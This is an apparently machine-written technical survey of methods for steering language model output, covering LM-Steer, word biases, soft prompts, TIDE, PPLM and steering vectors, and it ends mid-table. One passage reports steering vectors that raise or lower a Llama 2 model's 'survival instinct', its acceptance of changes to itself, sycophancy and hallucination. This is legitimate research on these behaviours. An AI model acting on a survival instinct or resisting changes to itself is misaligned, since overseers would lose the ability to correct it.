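In a third experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote usable programs for 99 per cent of the 1,222 skills in a standard profile of English grammar. With these programs and 16 drafts, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 89 per cent of the time on beginner skills and 75 per cent on the most advanced ones. Prompting GPT-5.4 directly succeeded 95 and 96 per cent of the time, respectively, so SMC is mainly useful here when the model must be small enough to run on a learner's device.

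## Editing word embeddings and word scores

Writing dozens of drafts for every text takes a lot of computation. It takes much less to control a model by changing the last step of its calculation, where it takes the dot product of the final hidden activation c and each token's output embedding e to get the logits. One can edit the embeddings, edit the activation or add numbers to the logits, and some of these edits are equivalent. One can also edit the input embeddings, which represent the words the model reads.

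### LM-Steer

Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, introduced LM-Steer, which transforms every output embedding with the same matrix:

e′ = (I + εW)e

Here I is the identity matrix, W is a square matrix learned from labelled text, and ε is the control strength. Training keeps the base model's weights fixed and adjusts W so that the model gives high probability to text with the attribute under +ε and to text with the opposite attribute under −ε. A second matrix, which has the same sign for both classes, captures how the training texts as a whole differ from ordinary web text.

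In GPT-2 Large, each embedding has 1,280 numbers, so the matrix W contains about 1.6 million, or 0.2 per cent of the model's size. Two attributes can be combined by adding their matrices, each with its own strength. When Han and colleagues did this for sentiment and toxicity, the two affected each other because negative text also tends to be more toxic.

### The same edit on the final activation

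The new logit of a token is the dot product of c with its transformed embedding. Writing ᵀ for the transpose, which swaps a matrix's rows and columns, we get

c·(I + εW)e = cᵀ(I + εW)e = ((I + εW)ᵀc)ᵀe = ((I + εW)ᵀc)·e

The middle step uses the rule that (Aᵀc)ᵀ = cᵀA for any matrix A. Transforming all the embeddings therefore gives exactly the same logits as leaving them unchanged and multiplying the final activation by (I + εW)ᵀ.

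Take c = (1, 0), two words with embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), ε = 0.5 and

W = [[0, 1], [0, 0]]

Both original logits are 1, so the words are equally likely. The transformed embeddings are (1.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), which gives logits of 1.5 and 0.5. Editing the activation instead turns c into (1, 0.5), and its dot products with the original embeddings are again 1.5 and 0.5. Either way, the first word's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.73.

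Han and colleagues' software edits the activation instead of the stored word vectors. This is faster, and many models use the same embeddings for input and output, so changing the stored vectors would also change how the model processes its input. The software multiplies c by W instead of by W's transpose. In the example, the edit would then have no effect, because Wc is (0, 0). The order does no harm in practice, because training and generation both use it, so training learns the transposed matrix.

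LM-Steer is thus as much an edit to a hidden activation as to word embeddings. It acts after the last layer, whereas an edit at a middle layer still passes through the layers above it. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) bases its account of steering on the same product of a context vector and a word vector.

### Fixed word biases

A simpler edit adds a constant vector w to the final activation:

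(c + w)·e = c·e + w·e

The extra term w·e depends on the word but not on the context, so it gives each word a fixed bias. A bias of 1 multiplies a word's odds against any unbiased word by 2.7 in every context. The matrix W adds the term εc·We, which contains c, so the bias it gives a word varies with the context. The table adds two more contexts to the example and compares W with the constant vector (0, 0.5).

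| Final activation | Original logits | With W | With the constant vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 1 | 1.5, 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| (−1, 0) | −1, −1 | −1.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −1.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 1.5, −1.5 |

The constant vector shifts the scores toward the first word by the same amount in all three contexts. W also shifts them toward the first word in the first context, but it shifts them toward the other word in the second and has no effect in the third.

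Han and colleagues illustrate the weakness of fixed biases with a model that always writes "AB" but should write "AB" and "BA" equally often. Suppose, to avoid probabilities of zero, that the model starts with A 99 per cent of the time and then switches to the other letter 99 per cent of the time. A bias of 4.6 in favour of B makes the two letters equally likely at the start. But it also makes them equally likely after a B, where A should follow, so a quarter of the texts are "BB".

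Learning a separate bias for each word is more flexible than adding a constant vector w, because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and w has only 1,280 numbers. Like w, the biases are the same in every context.

A fixed bias can still have a large effect. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train a single vector that they added to the output of a model's last layer. The model rescales its activations after that point, so the resulting biases vary somewhat in size. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector closed more than half the gap between the base model and full fine-tuning. It mostly raised the probability of "To" as the first word of the answer. Appending "To" to each prompt without the vector raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

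On Llama 3.1 8B the vector had a weaker effect and favoured "Step". With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, appending "Step" to the prompt worked better than using the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that this is because the vector stays active after the first word and disturbs later ones.

### What LM-Steer's theorem assumes

Han and colleagues motivate their method with a theorem that changing the style of text is equivalent to applying a linear transformation to the output embeddings. The proof assumes that a hidden Markov model generates the text and that the language model reproduces it exactly. Each hidden state has a vector with some coordinates for meaning and others for style, and a change of style alters only the style coordinates of the starting state. The proof also requires the coordinates to be uncorrelated and equal in overall size, and the style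 coordinates to satisfy a further independence condition.

The proof's most restrictive assumption is that the probability of the next word equals c·e, without a softmax. In a real model c·e is a logit, so a matrix that would change the probabilities correctly under the theorem changes their logarithms instead.

Han and colleagues checked whether the conditions on the state vectors can all hold at once by searching numerically for a 200-state hidden Markov model that met them. They came very close in all four attempts. The search shows that such models exist, but it does not show that English resembles one.

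They also prove that LM-Steer can turn any distribution over texts of limited length into any other. In the proof, they choose the activations and embeddings as well as W, and give every possible beginning of a text its own coordinate, so the construction amounts to a lookup table. In a trained model, c and e are already fixed and have only a thousand or so coordinates. The proof is therefore weak evidence of what W can do there, and the main support for LM-Steer comes from experiments.

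### LM-Steer's results

The main experiment repeats the toxicity test from the DExperts paper, with the following results.

| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with few parameters) | 21.0% | 21.1 |
| Fixed bias for each word | 15.4% | 18.3 |
| DExperts, large guides | 12.8% | 32.4 |
| Retrained word embeddings | 9.5% | 20.4 |
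| MuCoLa | 8.8% | 29.9 |
| LM-Steer, GPT-2 Small | 12.9% | 36.9 |
| LM-Steer, GPT-2 Medium | 5.9% | 43.6 |
| LM-Steer, GPT-2 Large | 8.9% | 28.3 |

The three versions of LM-Steer run on models with 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, so only the largest is directly comparable with most of the other rows. Han and colleagues list the unsteered GPT-2 as the 117-million version, but its figures are those the DExperts paper gave for GPT-2 Large. The sizes they list for DExperts also seem to be those of its guides.

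LM-Steer on GPT-2 Large beats DExperts and matches MuCoLa, and it takes 1.24 times as long as ordinary generation, compared with 24 times for MuCoLa. But the figures for DExperts and MuCoLa are identical to those in earlier papers, so Han and colleagues probably copied them. If so, the toxicity scores may not be comparable, because the Perspective service that produces them changes over time. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) re-ran all their baselines for this reason in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*. Han and colleagues also used GPT-2 Large to measure perplexity, which probably favours text generated by the same model.

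The fixed bias alone achieves about 85 per cent of LM-Steer's reduction in toxicity. Much of the toxicity the classifier detects apparently comes from a limited set of words, which a model can avoid regardless of context. Retraining the whole table of word embeddings gives almost the same toxicity rate as LM-Steer, with lower perplexity. Han and colleagues nevertheless rank it below LM-Steer, for which the most toxic continuation scored lower on average (0.249 against 0.289). Retraining the table also means training roughly 40 times as many numbers as W contains.

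Context matters more for sentiment. On prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively, the fixed bias produced positive text 25.6 per cent of the time, at a perplexity of 99.5. LM-Steer on GPT-2 Large did so 41.2 per cent of the time, at a perplexity of 41.2, slightly better than DExperts on both measures. LM-Steer was worse than DExperts at steering positive prompts towards negative text, as 54.8 per cent of its continuations remained positive, compared with 36.0 per cent for DExperts.

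A sweep over control strengths on separate development prompts shows a gradual trade-off. The unit is the default strength, 0.001.

| Strength | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.0% | 24.2 |
| 3 | 27.8% | 24.8 |
| 5 | 19.8% | 26.4 |
| 8 | 11.8% | 31.3 |

In the main test, which used a strength of 5, the toxicity rate was 8.9 per cent, less than half the rate on the development prompts. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

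Human judges saw little difference in toxicity between LM-Steer and GPT-2. Four students compared 50 pairs of texts and found LM-Steer's less toxic in 24.5 per cent of judgements and more toxic in 19.0 per cent, with ties in the rest. Han and colleagues call LM-Steer significantly less toxic, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance in 200 judgements. LM-Steer differed most clearly from DExperts in staying on topic more often, by 32.0 per cent to 11.5 per cent.

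LM-Steer also works on somewhat larger models. On GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, it cut the toxicity rate from 22.9 to 12.4 per cent without raising perplexity. But it did not easily override a prompt. With prompts for generally appreciative reviews, steering GPT-J towards negative text only lowered the share of positive output from 94.0 to 82.8 per cent.

Because each model has its own embeddings, using W on another model requires a translation. If a matrix H maps the new model's embeddings and activations to the old model's, so that e = He′ and c = Hc′, then

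cᵀWe = c′ᵀ(HᵀWH)e′

and HᵀWH is the matrix for the new model. Han and colleagues estimated H from 4,000 tokens that both models share. The fit was imprecise, and they had to cut the strength to a tenth to keep generation stable, but part of the effect on toxicity survived.

Inspecting W also shows which directions in embedding space it changes most. Several correspond to insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Another groups "bombed" and "gun" with "Republicans" and "Jeb", which suggests that W also reflects the topics people argued about in the training comments. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the method is better at controlling wording than sentence structure or a line of argument.

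### Biases from word counts

Fixed biases don't have to come from training. SWAI, the method that An and colleagues propose, computes them by counting words. For each token it compares the odds of the token in texts with the attribute and in the remaining texts:

s(v) = ln [n / (N − n)] − ln [m / (M − m)]

z(v) = s(v) / √(1/n + 1/m)

Here n is the token's count among the N tokens of the target texts, and m is its count among the M tokens of the other texts. The full formula adds a small amount to each count to avoid extreme values for rare words.

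Dividing by the square root, an estimate of the standard error, gives more weight to differences based on more occurrences. Suppose one word occurs 300 times in 100,000 tokens of elementary text and 100 times in 200,000 tokens of harder text, while another occurs 3 times in the elementary text and once in the harder text. Both are six times as frequent in the elementary text, so s is 1.79 for each, but z is 15.5 for the common word and 1.6 for the rare one. In news articles, "people" and "very" are among the highest-scoring words for the elementary level, while "being", "by" and "which" score highly for the advanced level.

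At each step SWAI takes the base model's 100 most probable tokens, selects the 50 with the highest z and adds 1.5 to their logits. This multiplies their odds against the other tokens by 4.5. If the selected tokens had a combined probability of 0.40, it rises to 0.75. A word may be in the top half of the candidates in one context and not in another, so its bias depends partly on the context. Restricting the bias to the 100 most probable tokens keeps SWAI from promoting words that make no sense in the context.

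An and colleagues tested SWAI on rewriting news articles at three reading levels and rewriting requests at three levels of politeness. GPT-4o judged the outputs. The figures are for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Reading level, accuracy | Perplexity | Politeness, accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.1% | 12.0 | 56.7% | 18.6 |
| GeDi | 39.0% | 11.9 | 22.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts | 35.1% | 13.1 | 68.8% | 15.6 |
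| SWAI | 84.5% | 8.9 | 77.2% | 25.9 |

The table overstates SWAI's advantage over prompting because the model had no instruction tuning. The comparison with DExperts on reading level is also doubtful, because DExperts scored exactly zero for agreement beyond chance. This suggests that the judge assigned nearly all its texts to the same level. On toxicity, SWAI was slightly more accurate than DExperts (78.3 per cent against 76.9) but had a lower F1 score (0.55 against 0.59), a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms.

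The word scores carry information about reading level. When An and colleagues shuffled the scores among the tokens and kept everything else the same, accuracy fell by 28 to 46 points, depending on the level. Using the scores for advanced text when the aim was elementary text reduced accuracy from 91.7 to 9.5 per cent. Elementary texts were limited to 650 tokens and advanced ones to 1,000, but these controls make it unlikely that text length explains the result.

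Three human annotators confirmed the effect, but it was weaker in their ratings than in GPT-4o's. They recognized the intended level in 78 per cent of elementary texts, 63 per cent of intermediate ones and 73 per cent of advanced ones. The strength of the bias also needs tuning. Accuracy was 64.7 per cent at a bias of 1.0 and fell again at 2.0 and above, so the headline figure, obtained at 1.5, is the best of four settings on the same task.

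These tests measure whether the text has the right level, but not whether a rewritten article keeps its meaning. A list of simple words can make a text easier to read without making it more accurate. One of the elementary examples, about the Amazon, wrongly implies that the rainforest is in Africa: "There are other rainforests in other parts of Africa."

### Why n-gram biases failed

Ahmed also added word statistics to the logits, but found only one setting that worked, a strength of 0.1 with *Don Quixote*. With news headlines or scientific abstracts as the source, every strength above zero made the text less like the source. For the news headlines, the share of generated tokens that were among the source's 5,000 most common fell from 83 per cent without steering to 45 per cent at a strength of 0.9. Ahmed attributes this to a conflict between statistics that cover at most three words and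 a model that uses the whole context.

The formula itself offers a simpler explanation. It changes each logit to

z′ = z + λ Σ_n w_n ln P_n

where P_n is the token's probability in the source after the preceding n − 1 tokens, and w_n is a weight for each n. The method changes only tokens that appear in the source's tables and leaves all others as they are. But the logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the change can only lower a logit.

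Suppose a token has a probability of 0.5 after the last two tokens, another has 0.01, and a third never follows them in the source. With λ = 1 and Ahmed's weight of 0.6 for sequences of three tokens, their logits change by −0.42, −2.76 and 0. The second token's logit falls more than the first's, as it should if the first token is more typical of the source. But the third token's logit doesn't fall at all, although that token is the least typical. If the software follows the published formula, stronger steering pushes the model towards words that the source doesn't use, as Ahmed observed.

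SWAI avoids this problem by promoting words that are more frequent in the target texts than elsewhere. DExperts uses a similar contrast between two models. Ahmed's results are therefore weak evidence against word statistics in general, but they show that a method can fail badly when it rewards words for being absent from a table.

Prompting did much better in Ahmed's test than in An and colleagues'. The perplexity of the generated text, measured with the source's statistics, was 25 per cent lower when the strength was 0.1 and 77 per cent lower when the prompt simply requested the style of Cervantes. This comparison favours prompting because a famous author's style is easy to name in a prompt and the model may have learned it in training. The test also used only 20 prompts.

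### Soft prompts

Editing the input embeddings has less predictable effects than editing the output embeddings, because every layer of the model then processes the change. It can also affect more than word choice. The most common method is the soft prompt, which *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) defines as a matrix s of L vectors, each with as many numbers as a word embedding. The model receives

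[s₁, …, s_L, x₁, …, x_T]

where x₁ to x_T are the embeddings of the user's text. Training adjusts only s, usually to raise the probability of example outputs. With 20 vectors of 4,096 numbers, that means about 82,000 trained numbers for a model with 8 billion parameters.

The vectors don't have to match real words, so gradients can adjust them continuously, whereas finding the best wording for an ordinary prompt means searching through discrete alternatives. But people can't read the resulting vectors. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021) describes several compromises, such as starting training from the embeddings of a written prompt or inserting a few trainable vectors into a written prompt.

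Prefix-tuning supplies trained vectors at every layer. *Control Prefixes for Parameter-Efficient Text Generation* (2021) reports that, in the original prefix-tuning work, this worked better for generating text than supplying vectors only at the input. The paper's own method adds vectors for particular attributes to a larger shared prefix that describes the task. *Controlled Text Generation using T5 based Encoder-Decoder Soft Prompt Tuning* (2022) describes earlier work that trained soft prompts for separate attributes on GPT-2 and combined several to produce text with all of those attributes.

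### Optimizing the prompt's own embeddings

A soft prompt is the same for every input. TIDE, the method that Saglam and Kalogerias propose, instead adjusts the embeddings of each individual prompt until the continuation is no longer toxic, and it requires no training. Let X be the matrix of the prompt's embeddings and Φ(X) the toxicity score of the text that the model writes from it. Gradients are unavailable, because the scoring service reveals only its final score. TIDE therefore estimates the slope by trying small random changes U_i:

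g = (1/N) Σ_i [(Φ(X + μU_i) − Φ(X)) / μ] U_i

where μ sets the size of the changes and N is 8 or 16.

Suppose the prompt were a single number and the original continuation had a toxicity of 0.80. Raising the number by 0.1 might give 0.70, and lowering it by 0.1 might give 0.85. The two terms are then −1 and −0.5, so g, their average, is −0.75 and the number should go up. TIDE takes a step of fixed length against g, pulls the embeddings back if they have moved too far from the original direction, and stops as soon as the toxicity is below 0.5.

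Saglam and Kalogerias used 1,199 prompts that often lead to toxic text and generated three continuations of each at a temperature of 0.1. The table compares TIDE with RAD at a middle setting of RAD's control strength. RAD uses a trained reward model to adjust the next-token scores. They measured perplexity with a larger model from the same family.

| Method | GPT-2 Large, toxic | Perplexity | Llama 3.1 8B, toxic | Perplexity |
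|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.9% | 4.1 | 61.7% | 3.5 |
| RAD | 6.6% | 6.3 | 9.8% | 5.2 |
| TIDE | 0.3% | 5.5 | 6.0% | 5.2 |

TIDE has an advantage here because it optimizes the same score used to evaluate it. With a different toxicity classifier and RAD settings that gave similar perplexity, the two methods were almost level on GPT-2 Large and Llama. The average toxicity of the worst continuation was 0.114 for TIDE and 0.121 for RAD on GPT-2 Large, and 0.123 and 0.127 on Llama. TIDE's lead was larger on Qwen3 4B, where it scored 0.091 and RAD scored 0.237.

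Saglam and Kalogerias describe the direction of each step as near-optimal under standard smoothness assumptions. That seems doubtful with so few random changes. The embeddings of a ten-token prompt for Llama 3.1 8B contain 40,960 numbers, so an estimate from 16 random changes would typically be almost perpendicular to the true gradient, with a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Some of TIDE's success may come from trying many variations and stopping when one passes the test. Adding random noise to the embeddings and keeping the least toxic result would be a useful comparison, but the baselines don't include it.

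The edited embeddings always remained closest to those of the original words, so converting them back to text gave the original prompt. A model's output can thus change a great deal even when its input appears to be the same. On Llama 3.1 8B, TIDE's search took an average of 9 seconds per prompt, compared with 1 second for RAD, although TIDE finished half of the prompts in less than about 3 seconds. At a temperature of 1.0, a single continuation is less representative, so TIDE had to average the toxicity of eight continuations for every change it tried.

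## Editing hidden activations, from classifier gradients to steering vectors

An edit to hidden activations passes through only the layers that follow it, while an edit to the input embeddings passes through every layer and an edit to the logits passes through none. Early methods used gradients to search for a new edit for each token or sentence. Many later methods compute a vector in advance from example texts and add it to the activations as the model generates text.

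### How PPLM edits keys and values

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, the slow baseline in several of the comparisons above. The method leaves GPT-2 Medium unchanged and adds a small attribute model, either a list of topic words or a single-layer classifier with about a thousand trained parameters per attribute.

PPLM edits the keys and values that the model stores for earlier tokens. Attention, the mechanism through which a transformer uses the preceding text, computes a key and a value for every token in each layer. When a layer processes a later token, it compares that token with the stored keys to determine how much of each value to use. Later predictions depend on the earlier text only through these keys and values, and Dathathri and colleagues describe the edits as "gradual reinterpretations of the past".

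For each new token, PPLM takes the following steps:

1. The model predicts the next token as usual, and the attribute model scores the prediction.
2. A backward pass calculates how the score would change with each stored key and value.
3. PPLM shifts the keys and values slightly in the direction that raises the score. It makes three to ten such updates per token.
4. The model predicts the token again from the shifted keys and values. PPLM mixes this prediction with the original one and draws a token from the result.

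If H stands for the stored keys and values and ΔH for the edit, which starts at zero, each update is

ΔH ← ΔH + α g / ‖g‖^γ, with g = ∇ ln p(a | H + ΔH)

where α is the step size. With γ = 1, every step has length α, however steeply the score changes.

For a word list, the score is the logarithm of the listed words' total probability. Raising it also makes related words more likely, because the edit changes the activations that the model uses to score its whole vocabulary. Given a list of science words, GPT-2 wrote "question" and "philosophers" before it reached "laws", the first word on the list. The classifier needs an embedding for the next token, which the model hasn't chosen yet, so PPLM uses the probability-weighted average of all token embeddings, much as Hu and colleagues did when training their autoencoder.

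### Why unchecked gradients produce unnatural text

The attribute score corresponds only to the factor p(a|x) in Bayes' rule. A sentiment classifier learns to separate positive from negative sentences written by people, so it never learns to recognize a sentence that no one would write. Following its gradient can therefore lead to activations that the classifier scores as extremely positive but that produce nonsense. Dathathri and colleagues compare the results to adversarial examples, and gradient edits to latent vectors carry the same risk.

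PPLM has two safeguards, which both bring back the factor p(x). The updates also reduce the KL divergence between the edited and original next-token distributions, with a weight of 0.01. The final mixing step then combines the edited distribution p̃ with the original p:

p_mix(v) ∝ p̃(v)^s p(v)^(1−s)

The share s is usually between 0.8 and 0.95. Suppose the updates raise an odd word's probability from 0.0001 to 0.2. Before rescaling, mixing lowers it to 0.14 with s = 0.95 and to 0.04 with s = 0.8. A word whose probability hardly changed stays roughly the same, so mixing mainly affects words that were very unlikely under the original model.

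### PPLM's ablation and human ratings

Dathathri and colleagues tested the gradient edits with and without a second technique, which generates several drafts and keeps the one the attribute model scores highest. People judged each text's topic or sentiment and rated its fluency from 1 to 5.

| Variant | On topic | Fluency, topic test | Intended sentiment | Fluency, sentiment test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
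| GPT-2, one draft | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| GPT-2, best of several drafts | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Gradient edits, one draft | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Gradient edits, best of several drafts | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

The edits produced almost all the topic control. For sentiment, choosing among ordinary drafts worked as well as the edits and gave more fluent text. Strongly positive or negative text is fairly common in GPT-2's output, so a few drafts often include a suitable one, but text about a given topic is rarer. Combining the two techniques worked much better than either alone.

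In the sentiment test, the edits lowered the human fluency rating from 3.54 to 2.79, but perplexity did not reflect the damage (42.1 without edits and 41.8 with them).

Dathathri and colleagues also compared PPLM with a weighted decoding method that raised the attribute score by changing the output probabilities directly. Judges found 36 per cent of its texts on topic, compared with 48 per cent of PPLM's. The researchers concluded from this and the ablation that shifting hidden activations works better than reweighting the output. Yang and Klein's later results weaken that conclusion, because FUDGE also reweights the output and beat PPLM on topic by a wide margin. The earlier method was probably weak because its scores didn't account for the text still to come.

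PPLM's effect on toxicity depended on the prompt. With trigger phrases designed to provoke racist text, it cut the share of toxic outputs from 63.6 to 4.6 per cent. With three ordinary prompts that named ethnic or religious groups, the average share fell only from 10 to about 7 per cent, and the share for one prompt rose. This smaller effect fits the DExperts test, where PPLM made almost no difference on harmless prompts.

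### One vector for each sentence

PPLM computes a new edit for every token. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, asked whether a single vector could make an unmodified model write an entire sentence. They used the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and 768 numbers in each hidden activation. For a target sentence x, they started from a random vector z, added it to the activations and adjusted it by gradient descent to maximize

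Σ_t ln p(x_t | x_<t, z)

GPT-2's weights stayed fixed. In the test, the model received only the start-of-text token and the vector, and generated text by always choosing the most probable token. BLEU measured the overlap between its output and the target, which was one of 256 sentences from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia.

| Where they added the vector | At every position | At the first position only |
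|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 34.0 | – |
| Layer 6, after attention | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Layer 7, after the feedforward step | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| All layers | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| Output head | 6.7 | – |

The setup resembles an autoencoder in which GPT-2 is the decoder and gradient descent replaces the encoder. Different random starts led to similar vectors for the same sentence, and GPT-2 still reproduced the sentence almost perfectly from the average of eight such vectors.

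The vector is large enough to store the whole sentence, which makes perfect recovery less surprising. In 16-bit numbers, the vector takes up 1,536 bytes, while a 128-word sentence takes up about 900 bytes as plain text. Subramani and colleagues therefore repeated the test with shuffled sentences and with random tokens. GPT-2 reproduced real sentences best, shuffled ones less well and random tokens worst, which suggests that recovery also depends on what the model has learned about English.

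A VAE's training prepares it to turn random vectors into plausible text, but GPT-2's training does not. Of 24 random vectors drawn with the same average and spread as real steering vectors, only five produced full sentences. The others produced single tokens or fragments.

They also tried placing the trained vectors before the text, as in a soft prompt. This worked too, with BLEU scores of 81.7 for one vector and 98.7 for ten, but it was less efficient than using a single vector in a middle layer.

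### Changing sentiment with these vectors

To change the sentiment of a Yelp review, Subramani and colleagues first found the vector that reproduced it. They then added the difference between the mean vectors of 100 positive and 100 negative sentences, the same kind of offset used with autoencoders. "The desserts were very bland" stayed the same at strengths of 0.5 and 1.0, but became "the desserts were very tasty" at 1.5.

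The switch is sudden because the offset has no visible effect until it moves the sentence's vector out of the region that decodes to the same text. Within that region, the logits shift too little to change which token is most probable. Higher strengths often caused repetition. At 1.5, for instance, "the taste is excellent!" became "the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter", though at 2.0 it became "the taste is unpleasant."

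Overall, the method did about as well as the cross-aligned autoencoder and Shen and colleagues' denoising autoencoder, both of which required training a new model. The reserved code and back-translation did clearly better, although they used more data and a different test set. With only ten labelled sentences per class, the vectors were competitive with the autoencoders. But the method needed a separate gradient descent search for each sentence it rewrote.

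### Why the output head can control style but not reproduce a sentence

Despite the BLEU score of 6.7 at the output head, LM-Steer can control sentiment and toxicity by editing the final activation, because these tasks don't require an exact sentence. A constant vector at that point adds a fixed bias to each word's score. To produce "dogs chase cats", it can favour these three words over all others, but the base model still determines their order and when the sentence ends.

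Style control doesn't require words to appear in a particular order, so a bias towards "tasty" and against "bland" helps wherever the model is about to generate an adjective. A vector in a middle layer can also promote different words at different steps, such as "dogs" at the first and "chase" at the second, because the later layers combine it with the activations at each position.

Subramani and colleagues attribute the poor result to the model's low capacity above the output head, and suggest that methods such as DExperts might improve by acting on hidden activations instead. The recovery test only weakly supports that suggestion, because DExperts computes new scores from the text at every step and so doesn't have the limitation of a constant vector.

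### Activation addition

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, removed the gradient search. Their method, activation addition, takes two short prompts that differ in the desired property, such as "Love" and "Hate". The model reads each one, and the software records the activations h₊ and h₋ at the input to a chosen layer. While the model processes the user's prompt, the software changes the activations h at that layer to

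h + c(h₊ − h₋)

where c is the control strength. The method pads the shorter prompt so that both have the same number of tokens, and it adds the difference only at the first few positions of the user's text, with a separate vector for each. Later tokens feel the effect through attention. After "I hate you because", GPT-2 XL continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

With a vector for weddings added at the layer where it worked best, more than 90 per cent of this model's texts contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2 per cent without it. The vector also improved the model's predictions on sentences about weddings and left those on other sentences almost unchanged. In a separate test of factual knowledge, the model ranked the correct answers about as highly as before.

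Turner and colleagues then tested whether larger models would continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. Perplexity comes from a version of GPT-3.

| System | Positive to negative | Perplexity | Negative to positive | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 17.5% | 9.0 | 44.5% | 9.4 |
| OPT, activation addition | 43.2% | 24.2 | 56.4% | 21.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.8% | 5.8 | 41.7% | 6.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, activation addition | 26.8% | 8.6 | 66.9% | 15.2 |
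| FUDGE | 53.2% | 25.1 | 55.1% | 22.7 |
| PREADD (contrastive decoding) | 63.1% | 68.4 | 62.4% | 67.1 |

The vectors clearly changed the sentiment, but perplexity also rose. PREADD and FUDGE both had higher success rates than activation addition at turning positive reviews negative. PREADD, which ran on the same OPT model, was much less fluent, but FUDGE had almost the same perplexity as activation addition on OPT. Turner and colleagues write that only one method beat theirs at this task, and that it did so with a large loss of fluency, but this leaves out FUDGE's result.

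Different sampling settings make comparisons with the earlier methods less reliable. Turner and colleagues used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.3 and penalized repeated tokens. The figures they took from other papers came from sampling the full distribution without a penalty. Sampling only the most probable tokens usually lowers perplexity, so the different settings probably explain some of the gap in fluency.

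The effect on toxicity was small. The average score fell from 0.134 to 0.112 on OPT and from 0.114 to 0.108 on Llama 3.

### Averages over many examples

A vector from one pair of prompts also picks up incidental differences between them. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question followed by different answer letters, one for the answer that shows the behaviour and one for its opposite. The steering vector is

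v = (1/N) Σ_i [h(question_i, matching letter) − h(question_i, opposite letter)]

where h is the activation at the answer letter. During generation, the software adds v, multiplied by the control strength, at every position after the user's prompt.

This pairing addresses the entanglement that affected sentence autoencoders. Both halves of a pair contain the same question, so the content cancels within each pair, not just on average. The answer letter can still be a confound because the activations for A and B always differ. That difference cancels only if each letter is the matching answer about half the time.

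Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours on versions of Llama 2 trained for conversation. For four of these behaviours, the table shows the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter model assigned to the answer matching the behaviour in 50 new questions.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting changes to itself | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
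| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The sycophancy vector had little effect on this model. GPT-4 judged that most vectors changed the behaviour in the 7-billion-parameter model's free-form answers as intended, but that the refusal vector made almost no difference. On a general-knowledge test, the average probability of the correct answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. Stronger steering made the text noticeably worse.

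Vectors computed from the original Llama 2 also steered the chat version, so training for conversation had apparently left these directions largely intact. Computing a vector took less than five minutes on one GPU.

Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (*Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, 2024) compared recorded activations with Subramani and colleagues' trained vectors. They made a vector for each style, such as joy or Shakespearean English, by subtracting the average for all other styles from the average for that style. Training vectors for individual sentences took 150 hours on the Yelp reviews and produced 470 usable vectors. Recording activations took at most 8 hours per dataset and covered every sentence. On Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, the recorded activations also changed sentiment more strongly than the trained vectors did.

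Both kinds of vector could produce nonsense at high strengths. One answer, steered towards sadness, described "an elderly woman with a sadly sadly sadly". The Yelp vectors also captured the reviews' subject along with their sentiment, because the averaged examples weren't paired by content. Asked about a typical family's day in 1980, the positively steered model described a delicious breakfast, home-made lunches and a varied dinner. Factual questions, such as who painted the *Mona Lisa*, got nearly the same answers with or without steering.

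### Inference-time intervention and representation engineering

Kenneth Li and others published inference-time intervention in 2023. As Panickssery and colleagues describe it, the method acts on attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer that each have their own keys and values. Li's group trained simple classifiers to find the heads whose activations best separated true from false answers. They then shifted the activations at those heads in the direction from the average for false answers to the average for true ones. This made models more truthful on questions designed to mislead them, with little effect on fluency. According to Turner and colleagues, the method needs dozens of examples and adds the same vector at every position.

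Representation engineering, which Andy Zou and others introduced in the same year, includes techniques for locating high-level concepts such as honesty or emotion in a model's activations and for using the resulting directions to change its behaviour. Zou's group tested differences between averages as one way of finding a direction and used optimization for some of their edits. They found representations of emotion in the middle and later layers.

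| Method | Source of the edit | Where it acts | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | Attribute model | Stored keys and values, again for each token | During generation |
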